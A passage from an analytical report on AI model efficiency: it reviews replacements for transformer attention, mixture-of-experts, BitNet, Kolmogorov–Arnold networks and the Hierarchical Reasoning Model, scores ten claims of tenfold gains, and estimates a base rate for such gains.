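The largest of these savings are real, but only for very long inputs, such as whole code repositories or months of records. According to Sun, linear attention is in theory no more efficient than full attention below a few thousand tokens, so it wouldn't make a short question more efficient to process.

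### Replaced, absorbed or dropped

By autumn 2026, the designs that companies had published looked like this:

| Model | Released | Most layers | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | sparse attention (57 of 60) | 3 without it |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet (3 in 4) | sparse attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | KDA (34 of 45) | sparse attention |
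| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | compressed sparse attention (38 of 40) | sliding window |
| AliceAI-Foundation | November 2026 | KDA (3 in 4) | full attention |

The layer counts for the Qwen and GLM models come from 李, and those for DeepSeek's from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

None of these models uses RetNet or Hyena, so both count as dropped designs, at least at these laboratories. Some of their ideas survive elsewhere, since Gated DeltaNet and KDA also keep a fixed-size running summary. Linear attention and state-space layers have been more successful as parts of models than as whole models. Sparse attention was always closer to the transformer. *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs* reports that OpenAI published a version in 2019 and used it in GPT-3. According to the same article, leading Western companies don't disclose how much they use sparse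 attention now, so the table can't show what happens inside their models.

Whether anything has "replaced the transformer" depends on the definition. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the transformer architecture, according to its report. GLM-5.3-Flash is harder to classify, because three-quarters of its layers are recurrent and none of the others use full attention. Someone who predicted in 2023 that full attention would disappear from some large models could claim to have been right, but not someone who predicted that a recurrent network would do without attention altogether. Both might have called their forecast a bet against the transformer, so such a forecast needs precise wording before anyone assigns it a probability.

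### Did chips and software favour the transformer?

Advocates of these designs reply that the comparison has been unfair. Chips are fastest at large, regular multiplications, which suit attention, and engineers have spent years writing fast code for it. A replacement that needs fewer FLOPs may still run slowly because nobody has put the same work into its code.

There is good evidence for part of this. Sun reports that many linear designs spend their time moving data rather than calculating, even in training. He also lists three unsolved problems in serving them:

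- Linear attention tolerates low-precision numbers badly, although low precision is one of the main ways to save memory.
- An operator normally stores the keys and values of a conversation's earlier turns and reuses them. A running summary needs its own method for this.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. It was unclear how to do this efficiently with linear attention.

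DeepSeek's compressed attention creates a similar difficulty for drafting methods that propose a tree of alternative continuations. An ordinary cache has a separate entry for each token, so it can easily discard a rejected branch. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that DeepSeek-V4's cache combines several tokens in one entry, and that such an entry is valid only for the exact text that produced it. The engineers had to keep the branches consistent with the compressed history.

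Custom software recovers some of the loss. Lai and colleagues wrote their own code for selecting the best blocks, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 5.1 times as fast as the standard routine. But their 28.4x saving in attention compute produced only a 14.2x speedup in reading. Poor fit with the hardware could explain the remaining factor of two, which matters commercially but is small compared with a claimed gain of 100x.

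The argument explains the failures of recall much less well. Faster code gives the same answers, so it wouldn't have helped MiniMax's larger linear models retrieve the details they missed. Slow code could have hurt recall indirectly, because slow experiments leave less time to find good settings, and training aimed at recall did close much of the gap in the linear-attention language models described earlier. But MiniMax made a serious attempt, running 3,700 experiments, and ended up putting full attention back in the model.

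Software influenced which alternative to ordinary attention MiniMax chose. Sun thought all the serving problems looked solvable, yet eight months later the company moved to sparse attention instead of returning to linear layers. Lai and colleagues say they stayed close to ordinary attention to reuse existing software and hardware. Linear attention's software disadvantage is also shrinking. The Qwen team released fast code for Gated DeltaNet in April 2026, and *FlashQLA* (2026) covers splitting its work on long texts across several chips.

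Nobody has tested whether recurrent models would have outperformed attention on chips designed for them, since that would require building the chips. More fast memory could make a larger running summary practical and so improve recall, though a summary of any fixed size would still limit how much the model can recall.

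## How often have other claims of tenfold gains come true?

Of ten published claims of a tenfold or larger gain, two were fully confirmed, both only for the attention part of a model on texts of a million tokens or more. Three led to real but smaller gains, one failed, and four still lack a matched comparison. These counts depend heavily on the scoring rule and on which claims are included.

### Mixture-of-experts models

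In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores the sub-networks, called experts, for each token and sends the token through only the one or few with the highest scores. This lets developers add parameters without adding much arithmetic per token, but the chips still have to store every expert and send tokens to one another.

Sanderson and colleagues credit an early version, the Switch Transformer, with training about seven times as fast as an ordinary model that used the same FLOPs per token. One Switch model had 7 billion parameters, while the ordinary model it outperformed had 200 million. At two bytes per parameter, storing the Switch model takes 14 GB of memory and storing the ordinary model takes 0.4 GB.

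Later estimates are mostly lower. DeepSeekMoE 16B performed about as well as Llama 2 7B, a dense model, with 40% of the compute. That is a gain of 2.5x, though the two models were trained on different data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain at 2x, or perhaps 3x for DeepSeek's more refined design. The exceptions are the two studies Forethought cites, which estimate gains of 7x at 10²² FLOPs and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOPs. A gain that grows with compute can't explain why these two estimates differ, because the larger one is for the smaller compute budget.

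The design is now common in the largest models, so it counts as a commercial success even if its training gain is only 2x to 3x.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the missing baseline

People often cite DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, as an example of a tenfold gain. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the model's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better and took about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, or 11 times as many.

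That is true of the two training runs, but it doesn't measure the gain from any one method. The models learned from different text. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its own. DeepSeek also used a more compact form of attention and did part of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers. Llama came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in December, so DeepSeek had five more months of other people's research to draw on.

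If the mixture-of-experts design contributed 2x to 3x, everything else has to account for the remaining 3.7x to 5.5x. If it contributed 7x, only 1.6x is left. The chip hours are consistent with both possibilities. Separating the effects would require training an ordinary transformer on DeepSeek's data with DeepSeek's software, then adding the other changes one by one. Sanderson and colleagues, who calculated the 11x, warn about these confounders and consider the Switch Transformer's 7x more reliable.

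### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

Most models store each parameter in 16 bits. BitNet, a transformer from Microsoft Research, uses far fewer. In the BitNet b1.58 version, almost every parameter is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. To get these values, the program divides each table of parameters by its average absolute value, then rounds each result to the nearest of the three. If the average is 0.5, for example, 0.6 becomes 1, −0.1 becomes 0 and −1.4 becomes −1. Multiplying an input by one of these values means adding it, subtracting it or skipping it, so the chip needs hardly any multiplications.

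*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) claims a 71.4-fold saving in energy, but only for the arithmetic in matrix multiplication. Ma, Wang and colleagues calculated the figure from published estimates of how much energy each kind of addition and multiplication uses on a chip, as *BitNet* (2023) did for the first version.

They measured memory and speed against ordinary transformers that they trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and lower is better.

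| Parameters | Memory saving | Speedup | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, BitNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 2.6x | 1.2x | 12.33 | 12.87 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.9x | 1.7x | 11.25 | 11.29 |
| 3 billion | 3.6x | 2.7x | 10.04 | 9.91 |

BitNet's gains grow with model size, and by 3 billion parameters its quality equals the baseline's. At 70 billion parameters, it generated each token 4.1 times as fast. Its smaller memory needs also let it handle 11 times as many requests at once, which raised throughput 8.9-fold. But the quality tests stop at 3.9 billion parameters, so there are no reported quality results for the model with the largest speed gains.

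A year later, the same group trained a BitNet model with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, estimate that it uses 0.028 joules per token, compared with 0.347 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 12x saving at a similar average score. The measured speedup on an ordinary processor was 2.2x. The memory saving was 6.5x against the 16-bit version of Qwen but only 1.75x against a 4-bit version, which is what someone short of memory would probably use. (BitNet did score higher than the 4-bit versions on average.)

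Standard hardware can also eliminate the speedup. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a similar model that took 9.41 milliseconds per token on an older Nvidia chip, while the 32-bit version took 9.52. The model used 2.4 times less memory, but it ran on standard multiplication routines, so the simpler arithmetic made it barely faster. Developers still release models of this kind, and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites recent ones from Prism ML and OpenBMB.

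### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary network multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds them up and passes each sum through a fixed curve. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a curve for each connection and adds the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2024, reported that on one differential equation a network with about 100 parameters was more accurate than an ordinary network with about 10,000, a hundred times as many. But they also said that training was usually ten times slower for the same number of parameters.

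Shukla and colleagues compared the two designs on a range of differential equations later that year. The original version was less accurate and less efficient than ordinary networks, and modified versions roughly matched them. The idea is still popular with some people in scientific computing, partly because they can inspect the learned curves. The original figure is not evidence about language models in either direction, since it came from networks millions of times smaller.

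### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a puzzle-solving network with only 27 million parameters. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two connected modules. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point, and the cycle repeats. An outer loop feeds the result back in for further refinement. Trained on about 1,000 examples, the model (HRM) solved 40.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high solved 34.5%.

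The "100x" figure comes from VentureBeat's *New AI architecture delivers 100x faster reasoning than LLMs*, not from those results. In the article, Sapient's chief executive estimated that the design could complete a task 100 times faster. The article gives no timing, baseline or list of tasks.

The organisation that runs the puzzles tested the model on hidden ones and took its design apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which it calls impressive for the size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It then looked for the source of the performance:

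- An ordinary transformer of the same size, put in the same training program without any tuning, came within about 5 percentage points. HRM also used more compute than this transformer, which may explain part of the gap.
- Going from no refinement to one round in the outer loop added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Training only on the demonstration pairs of the 400 puzzles in the test still gave 31%, so most of the skill came from studying those particular puzzles.
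- The model identifies each puzzle by a number it learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

The last two points undermine the comparison with o3-mini-high, which nobody retrained for each batch of puzzles. ARC Prize's run included the training, so it took over nine hours for 100 puzzles and cost $1.48 per puzzle. ARC Prize didn't time a language model on the same work, so the 100x claim is still untested.

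Later work supports the loop more than the hierarchy. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that HRM and other looped models, including the much older Universal Transformer, kept improving over 16 steps on a grid puzzle, while an ordinary transformer did not improve. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, note that it is unclear how much of the smaller model's score comes from its architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or assumptions that suit these puzzles.

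### The same idea applied to language

Sapient's next claim was about HRM-Text, the $1,500 language model that Chen and colleagues cite. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HRM-Text* that training it took 96 to 432 times less compute than training open models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The 432x figure compares HRM-Text with Qwen3.5 2B, which scores higher on general knowledge (64.5 against 60.7 on MMLU) but much lower on school mathematics (53.0 against 84.5 on GSM8K). HRM-Text's training set of questions and answers included several large collections of mathematics problems. Some of the answers were synthetic, and the compute total excludes what other models used to write them.

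The paper also contains a much better comparison, in which all the models have about the same training compute:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained to predict questions and answers | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| The same, trained to predict only the answers | 47.7 | 69.8 |
| The same, with tokens in the question free to attend to later ones | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| HRM in place of the transformer, with both changes | 60.7 | 84.5 |

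On MMLU, the two training changes account for 12.6 of the 20.2 points gained, and the architecture for the other 7.6. This may overstate the architecture's share, since a transformer with 3 billion parameters reached 56.7 with the same compute. The remaining 4-point lead over that transformer is a real advantage, but nobody can convert it into a compute factor without results at several compute budgets. HRM-Text also uses about four times as much compute per token as a model of its size without loops, so running it uses up part of the compute saved in training.

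Others have taken up the design. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with under 2 billion parameters that uses the same architecture.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the token alone. The classic example, DistilBERT (2019), had 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, BERT, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tests. It was widely used, and nobody claimed a tenfold gain for it.

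Distillation probably matters more now than it did then. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. At that rate a tenfold saving takes just over two years, but it comes from a series of better teachers rather than one change. The saving also depends on somebody having paid to train the teacher. The big laboratories often distill their small models, and Ma and colleagues list Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B as examples.

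### The count

To enter the table below, a method needs a published factor of ten or more on a named resource. The candidates are the methods above and the attention replacements, with one row per method. The scores work like this:

- **Full:** the gain is tenfold or more, on the claimed resource, against a matched baseline, at the claimed scale.
- **Partial:** a matched comparison found a real gain on that resource or a closely related one, but it was below tenfold or nobody could put a factor on it.
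- **Failed:** a matched comparison found no gain.
- **Untested:** there is no matched comparison to go on.

| Method | Claim | Best evidence | Use in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 20x less training compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs | most estimates 2x to 7x | common in large models | partial |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11x fewer chip hours than Llama 3.1 405B | unmatched | succeeded by V4 | untested |
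| BitNet b1.58 | 71x less energy for matrix multiplication | 2.7x faster, 3.6x less memory at 3 billion parameters | some small models | partial |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | 100x fewer parameters on one equation | no gain on similar equations | scientific computing | failed |
| HRM | 100x less time per reasoning task | accuracy tested, time not | research | untested |
| HRM-Text | 96x to 432x less training compute | higher scores at equal compute | at least one later model | partial |
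| SubQ | almost 1,000x less attention compute at 12 million tokens | outside support for some figures only | company's own product | untested |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 28x less attention compute at 1 million tokens | operation count, with a 14x speedup in reading | MiniMax-M3 | full |
| Latent Sparse Attention | 23x to 72x less time for one layer at 10 million tokens | inventors' timings, with 2x to 9x for the whole model | research | full |
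| DeepSeek-V4 | 10x smaller cache at 1 million tokens than V3.2 | unmatched | DeepSeek's own models | untested |

That makes two full successes, three partial ones, one failure and four untested claims. Counting only full successes, the success rate is 20% if the untested claims all fail, 33% if they are left out, and 60% if they all come true.

Both full scores are generous because they depend on the developers' own counts and timings, and on the assumption that the more efficient attention gives equally good answers at those lengths. If a full score required independent confirmation, both would move to untested. The mixture-of-experts row should move up to full if the 20x estimate for those models is right.

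Under a looser rule that let claimants choose their own baseline and supply their own measurements or calculations, nine of the ten claims would pass. HRM's would fail because its 100x was only a chief executive's estimate. Five would pass if any real gain in a matched comparison counted, whatever its size. But the table contains no matched evidence of a tenfold saving on a whole model at the length of an ordinary chat.

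### Why the proportions are not a base rate

These ten cases were picked by hand, not sampled from a complete register of claims, so adding others could easily change the totals. BDH-CQ's claim of an 11x lower running cost would be another untested case. The growing transformer that Chen and colleagues tested would be another partial one, because its gain was twentyfold over GPT-3 but only 1.8x over a matched baseline. Mamba claimed only a fivefold speedup, so it doesn't qualify. RetNet and Hyena are missing because the evidence on them concerns quality and adoption rather than a measured saving. If being dropped by the laboratories counts as a failure, both can be added, which makes three failures out of twelve.

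Famous claims are more likely to be re-tested. ARC Prize examined HRM partly because it was so popular, with social media discussions of it drawing over 4 million views. If an obscure paper with the same weaknesses had reported the same 41% score, the result would probably still be unchallenged. A list built from well-known re-tests will therefore contain too many famous failures.

Relying on memory can make the success rate look too high. Mixture-of-experts models come to mind because so many laboratories use them, while equally promising ideas that failed are hard to recall. But laboratories may keep their best methods secret, and a real tenfold gain kept secret would never appear as a public claim.

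Vague claims are the hardest to deal with. "An ideal successor to Transformers" specifies no resource, scale or date, so it can't be proved wrong, and a list limited to claims with numbers leaves out much of the hype. The ten rows also carry less information than ten unrelated claims would, because two come from Sapient, two come from DeepSeek, and three concern attention on very long texts. A complete register would probably have an even larger share of untested claims, because few people will spend months of chip time checking a claim that hardly anyone has heard of.

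## How often has one change brought a tenfold gain to language models?

This has probably happened once since 2012. On most estimates, replacing recurrent networks with the transformer cut the compute needed to train a language model by more than a factor of ten, and no later architecture has clearly done the same. A simple calculation from that one case gives about a 25% chance that some new architecture will bring another tenfold gain in the next three years. Unlike the hand-picked list of claims, this count covers a whole field over a fixed period, but an estimate based on one case could be far off.

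### Why yearly rates don't answer the question

Forecasters usually quote progress in algorithms as a yearly rate. The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The law assumes that each parameter and each token of training text becomes more effective by a fixed percentage every year. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year.

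The range around that figure is wide. The paper's first version gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year.

Anson Ho, the first author, has since become more cautious about the number. In the Epoch AI essay, he accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the study assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, progress might be as much as nine times slower. The guess of about 10x a year mentioned earlier is Ho's own and also covers post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

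The highest estimates measure how fast the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line for each of several scores on an index of benchmarks, using the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slopes have a weighted average of about 60x a year and a median of 16x. The author expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

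Critics replied that the slopes for individual scores ran from 2x to 30,000x a year, so the overall estimate depends heavily on the averaging method. An inefficient first model also makes later ones look efficient. Leaving out two models suspected of this lowered the average to 44x but did not change the median. A more basic problem is that a later model can quickly match an earlier model's score without any new architecture, by training on that model's output or on text that resembles the benchmark.

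Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and notes that two of them agree. Ho estimates that training efficiency improves by close to 3x a year, and the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls at about the same rate, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes the fall in running costs to distillation, and the training gains mostly to the transformer's growing advantage at larger compute budgets.

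A yearly rate also doesn't show how large the individual gains were. Six gains of 1.2x each year compound to about 3x a year, and a single tenfold gain every 25 months averages out to the same rate. To count tenfold gains, we have to separate the total into the gains from each change.

### What the total is made of

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their rate to a gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023. They add that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x directly. Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from individual changes, using the small experiments described earlier and extending the results to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Because gains multiply, the shares below are shares of the logarithm:

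| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The second row is the correction of an error in how developers used their compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their finding is called the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it.

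Most of the gain in the third row comes from mixture-of-experts models, for which Gundlach and colleagues take a figure of 2x from other studies. The remaining 1.3x comes from the four transformer improvements they tested.

The rebuilt total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000x. Better training text, better tokenizers, overlooked changes or an error in the slope of the LSTM's curve could explain the difference. The earlier sensitivity test showed that the slope matters a lot, though the transformer's share remained the largest throughout.

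For the base rate, the question is whether the transformer's gain was above tenfold when it appeared. The estimates differ a good deal:

| Estimate | Conditions | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | statistical fit to published models, at 10²⁵ FLOPs | 7.2x (3.3x to 45.7x) |
| Sanderson and colleagues, as Gundlach and colleagues report | around 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 20x to 50x |
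| Hernandez and Brown, as Ho and colleagues report | translation, against a network from 2014 | 61x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2017 budgets | 77x |

Ho and colleagues get the lowest figure partly because, in their equation, the transformer lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimate at 4.6%, so its advantage hardly changes with compute. If the real advantage grows with compute, they can only attribute that growth to the passing years. They also didn't control for text length, which would tend to hide an advantage on long texts. A gain above tenfold therefore seems likely, but not certain given their central estimate.

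### Many small steps or a few large ones?

People who build language models tend to describe a steady stream of improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds ways to make its models more efficient. Most bring gains of about 1.2x, some about 2x, and "every once in a while" one brings about 10x. He guessed that the total gain was about 4x a year, up from the 1.68x his team estimated in 2020.

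Byrnes reads Amodei's passage as implying an efficiency gain of at least 3,000x over seven years, which would take more than three tenfold discoveries. He argues that this can't all be progress in learning algorithms. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably brought less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year. Several people replied that Amodei gave 4x as the current rate, not as the rate for the whole period. Byrnes accepted the point about the wording but doubted that progress was that much slower in the early years, when easy improvements were still available.

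The two also count different things. Amodei includes better use of the hardware, and says new generations of chips have the same effect. Another reply to Byrnes lists the hardware utilisation that developers reported for large training runs, which was 30% for a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% for big clusters from 2022 to 2025. Utilisation less than doubled, so it can't have supplied a tenfold gain for training as a whole.

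Amodei doesn't name any of the tenfold discoveries, so outsiders can't check them. Private methods do seem to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looks at how small a model can be and still reach a given benchmark score. It finds that company-specific methods contributed about as much to shrinking models as progress shared across the field. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the same study of 809 models, adds that scale alone explains 80% to 90% of performance among the leading models. A tenfold trade secret is therefore possible, but the best models lead mostly because of their size.

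#### The speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that records small improvements as they happen. Since 2024, entrants have competed to train a small transformer to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, using the same training text and eight chips of the same type. The model can use about 124 million parameters per token. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports that the records added up to a gain of roughly 30x by spring 2026. Almost all of the gain came from needing fewer FLOPs, and faster code contributed only about 1.1x.

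Gundlach converts this into 1.61x a year by spreading it over 2019 to 2026, because the starting point resembles GPT-2, which was released in 2019. But the entrants produced the 30x in about two years of competition, or more than 5x a year. Which rate is the better guide depends on whether they were mostly applying ideas the field had built up since 2019, which would favor the slower rate, or mostly inventing new ones.

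In a second contest, for a model with about 350 million parameters, the vast majority of records improved only modestly on the previous one. Most of the total gain came in essentially one jump, when an entrant brought over the improvements from the smaller contest. That jump combined small improvements, but it would look like one big breakthrough to anyone who saw only the second contest's results. The same can happen when a company releases a model after a year of unpublished work.

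The speedrun provides little evidence about rare large steps. Every entrant starts from a transformer, so the one large step we know of came before the contest, and a method that helps only larger models wouldn't show its gain under the size limit. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, also expects that some winning tricks won't work in larger models.

#### How much is data?

Beren Millidge thinks both sides overlook the training text. In an essay he calls "theoretically just vibes", he points out that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. He credits its larger and more carefully targeted datasets. As a test, he proposes training old and new architectures on old and new text with the same compute.

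Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained every combination at up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to a 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

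Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. That is about a third of the 44x that the two gains would give if multiplied together. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score roughly add up, but effects that add up in score don't necessarily multiply in compute savings.

The result may also differ in large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because those models have little capacity to spare for useless text. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

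Gundlach doubts that better text explains as much of the gain as Millidge thinks. GPT-2 went over a small dataset many times, while later copies of the model read more text once. Gundlach suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, gave 2x to 4x over the period, and that the rest came from using the text more sensibly. Some gains also can't be divided between data and algorithms. Someone replying to Byrnes pointed out that exercises for training a model to reason are useless without a method that can learn from them.

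It can be hard to tell whether a gain came from better methods or better data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two families of open models from 2023 used to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A critic of Byrnes cited this as a tenfold gain from better methods, but Byrnes replied that Gopher had been trained on about 20 times as much text from books. The dispute remains unsettled because nobody has trained the open models on Gopher's data.

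#### Where the two views meet

If the transformer was the only large step, progress should have slowed after it. Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown and found none. Progress was slightly faster after each cutoff year they tried, and clearly faster after 2017. Byrnes and Gundlach answer that the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, which can make one old discovery look like a series of new ones. Another commenter objected that Ho's data includes models of many sizes from the same years, which should let the fit separate the effect of size from that of date. That should work in principle, but the later models are mostly the larger ones, so the data separates the two effects poorly.

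Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period. The speedrun and the tests by Patel and Han start in 2019 or later, with a transformer as the baseline, and show many modest gains. Gundlach and colleagues start from the LSTM and find one gain larger than all the others combined. Both findings can be right if large gains are rare, with many small ones in the years between.

### A base rate from one event

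If tenfold improvements in architecture arrive at random, at a constant but unknown average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. To estimate the rate from very few events, we also need a prior, which is how plausible we considered each rate before looking at the record. When there is little other information, a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an event to the count.

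If k events happened in the past T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))^(k + ½)

From 2012 to 2026 is 14 years. With one event, the chance for the next three years is 1 − (14/17)^1.5, or about 25%. The result depends strongly on how many events we count:

| Tenfold events since 2012 | Within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
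| None | 3% | 9% | 24% |
| One | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Two | 16% | 38% | 74% |

The first row applies if the transformer's gain was 7x, which is Ho's central estimate. There are three main candidates for the second event in the last row.

*Mixture-of-experts models* are the only architectural one, and they qualify only if the highest of the earlier estimates, 20x, is right.

*The Chinchilla rule* gave a 3.7x efficiency gain at 2023 compute budgets, and the gain grows with compute. It passes tenfold at about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, according to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of only 2x to 4x for the largest models of their time. Gundlach and colleagues' formula also assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the old rule exactly, which few may have done.

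*Reasoning training*, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers, is the strongest candidate by size of gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about as much as using ten times the compute in the main training stage. But the models then write many more tokens per answer, so running them takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving.

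A forecast about architectures should leave out the last two, but a forecast about any kind of tenfold saving in training should probably include at least one of them. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts of this history and still arrive at 25% and 38%.

Amodei's account would give a much higher figure. For the sake of argument, Byrnes reads "every once in a while" as three times in seven years. At that rate, the formula would give 71% for the next three years. That would be the chance that a company finds a tenfold saving of any kind, including in data or software, whether or not it discloses it.

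Even with the count settled at one, the true rate is very uncertain. The middle 90% of the estimate runs from one event every 80 years to one every 3.5 years. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from the transformer's publication in 2017 gives 35%, while counting from just after it, with no events in nine years, gives 13%. Starting in 2012 is reasonable because modern deep learning took off then and Ho's data begins then, but that date was chosen with the knowledge that the transformer followed.

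The count of hundredfold gains is zero, because the transformer's gain at 2017 budgets was only 77x. The formula then gives a 9% chance of one within three years, nearly all of it from the half event in the prior. Counting the transformer's extrapolated 352x gain at 2023 budgets would bring the estimate back to 25%, but that gain took several years of growing budgets to reach a hundredfold.

The count could also be too low because large gains are hard to recognise early. Even the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was below tenfold in the smallest experiments. A design that will bring a tenfold gain in the largest models may already have been published with a reported gain of 1.5x.

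The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Many more people are looking for improvements now than in 2012. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared, and AI systems may add to the effort. But the easiest improvements may be gone, and in the nine years since the transformer was introduced, this growing effort has not clearly produced another improvement as large.

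However one adjusts it, the 25% is the chance that any new architecture, including one nobody has thought of yet, brings a tenfold gain, not the chance that a particular company's design will. If 100 serious proposals were competing, and the next success were certain to be among them, the average proposal would have a chance of about 0.25%. A particular design can deserve a much higher estimate, but only if evidence about that design supports it.

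### Jumps in other technologies

Because there are so few cases in language models, it helps to look at other technologies too. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the increase in explosive power per kilogram that came with the first nuclear weapons. Large jumps do happen, but the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so its ten cases can't be used to estimate the probability of a jump in an ordinary technology.

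The jumps AI Impacts was looking for were also far larger, relative to the trend, than a tenfold gain would be here. The field already improves by about 3x a year, so a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer was worth nearly two years of progress in algorithms.

Other kinds of algorithm may be a closer comparison. In a survey of more than 100 algorithm families, cited by Ho and colleagues, Sherry and Thompson found that many had stagnated while others had improved enormously. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families improved faster than hardware did. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a leading model of 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019. These are totals over many changes, so they don't show how often one change brought a tenfold gain.

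The pace of improvement within one field can change a great deal, so assuming a constant rate can lead to large errors. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Better algorithms made programs for it more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7x a year, the same as Ho's rate for language models. A later study found only a ninefold gain from about 2001 to 2020, or 12% a year.

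## How long does a real gain take to reach leading models, and how good have dated forecasts been?

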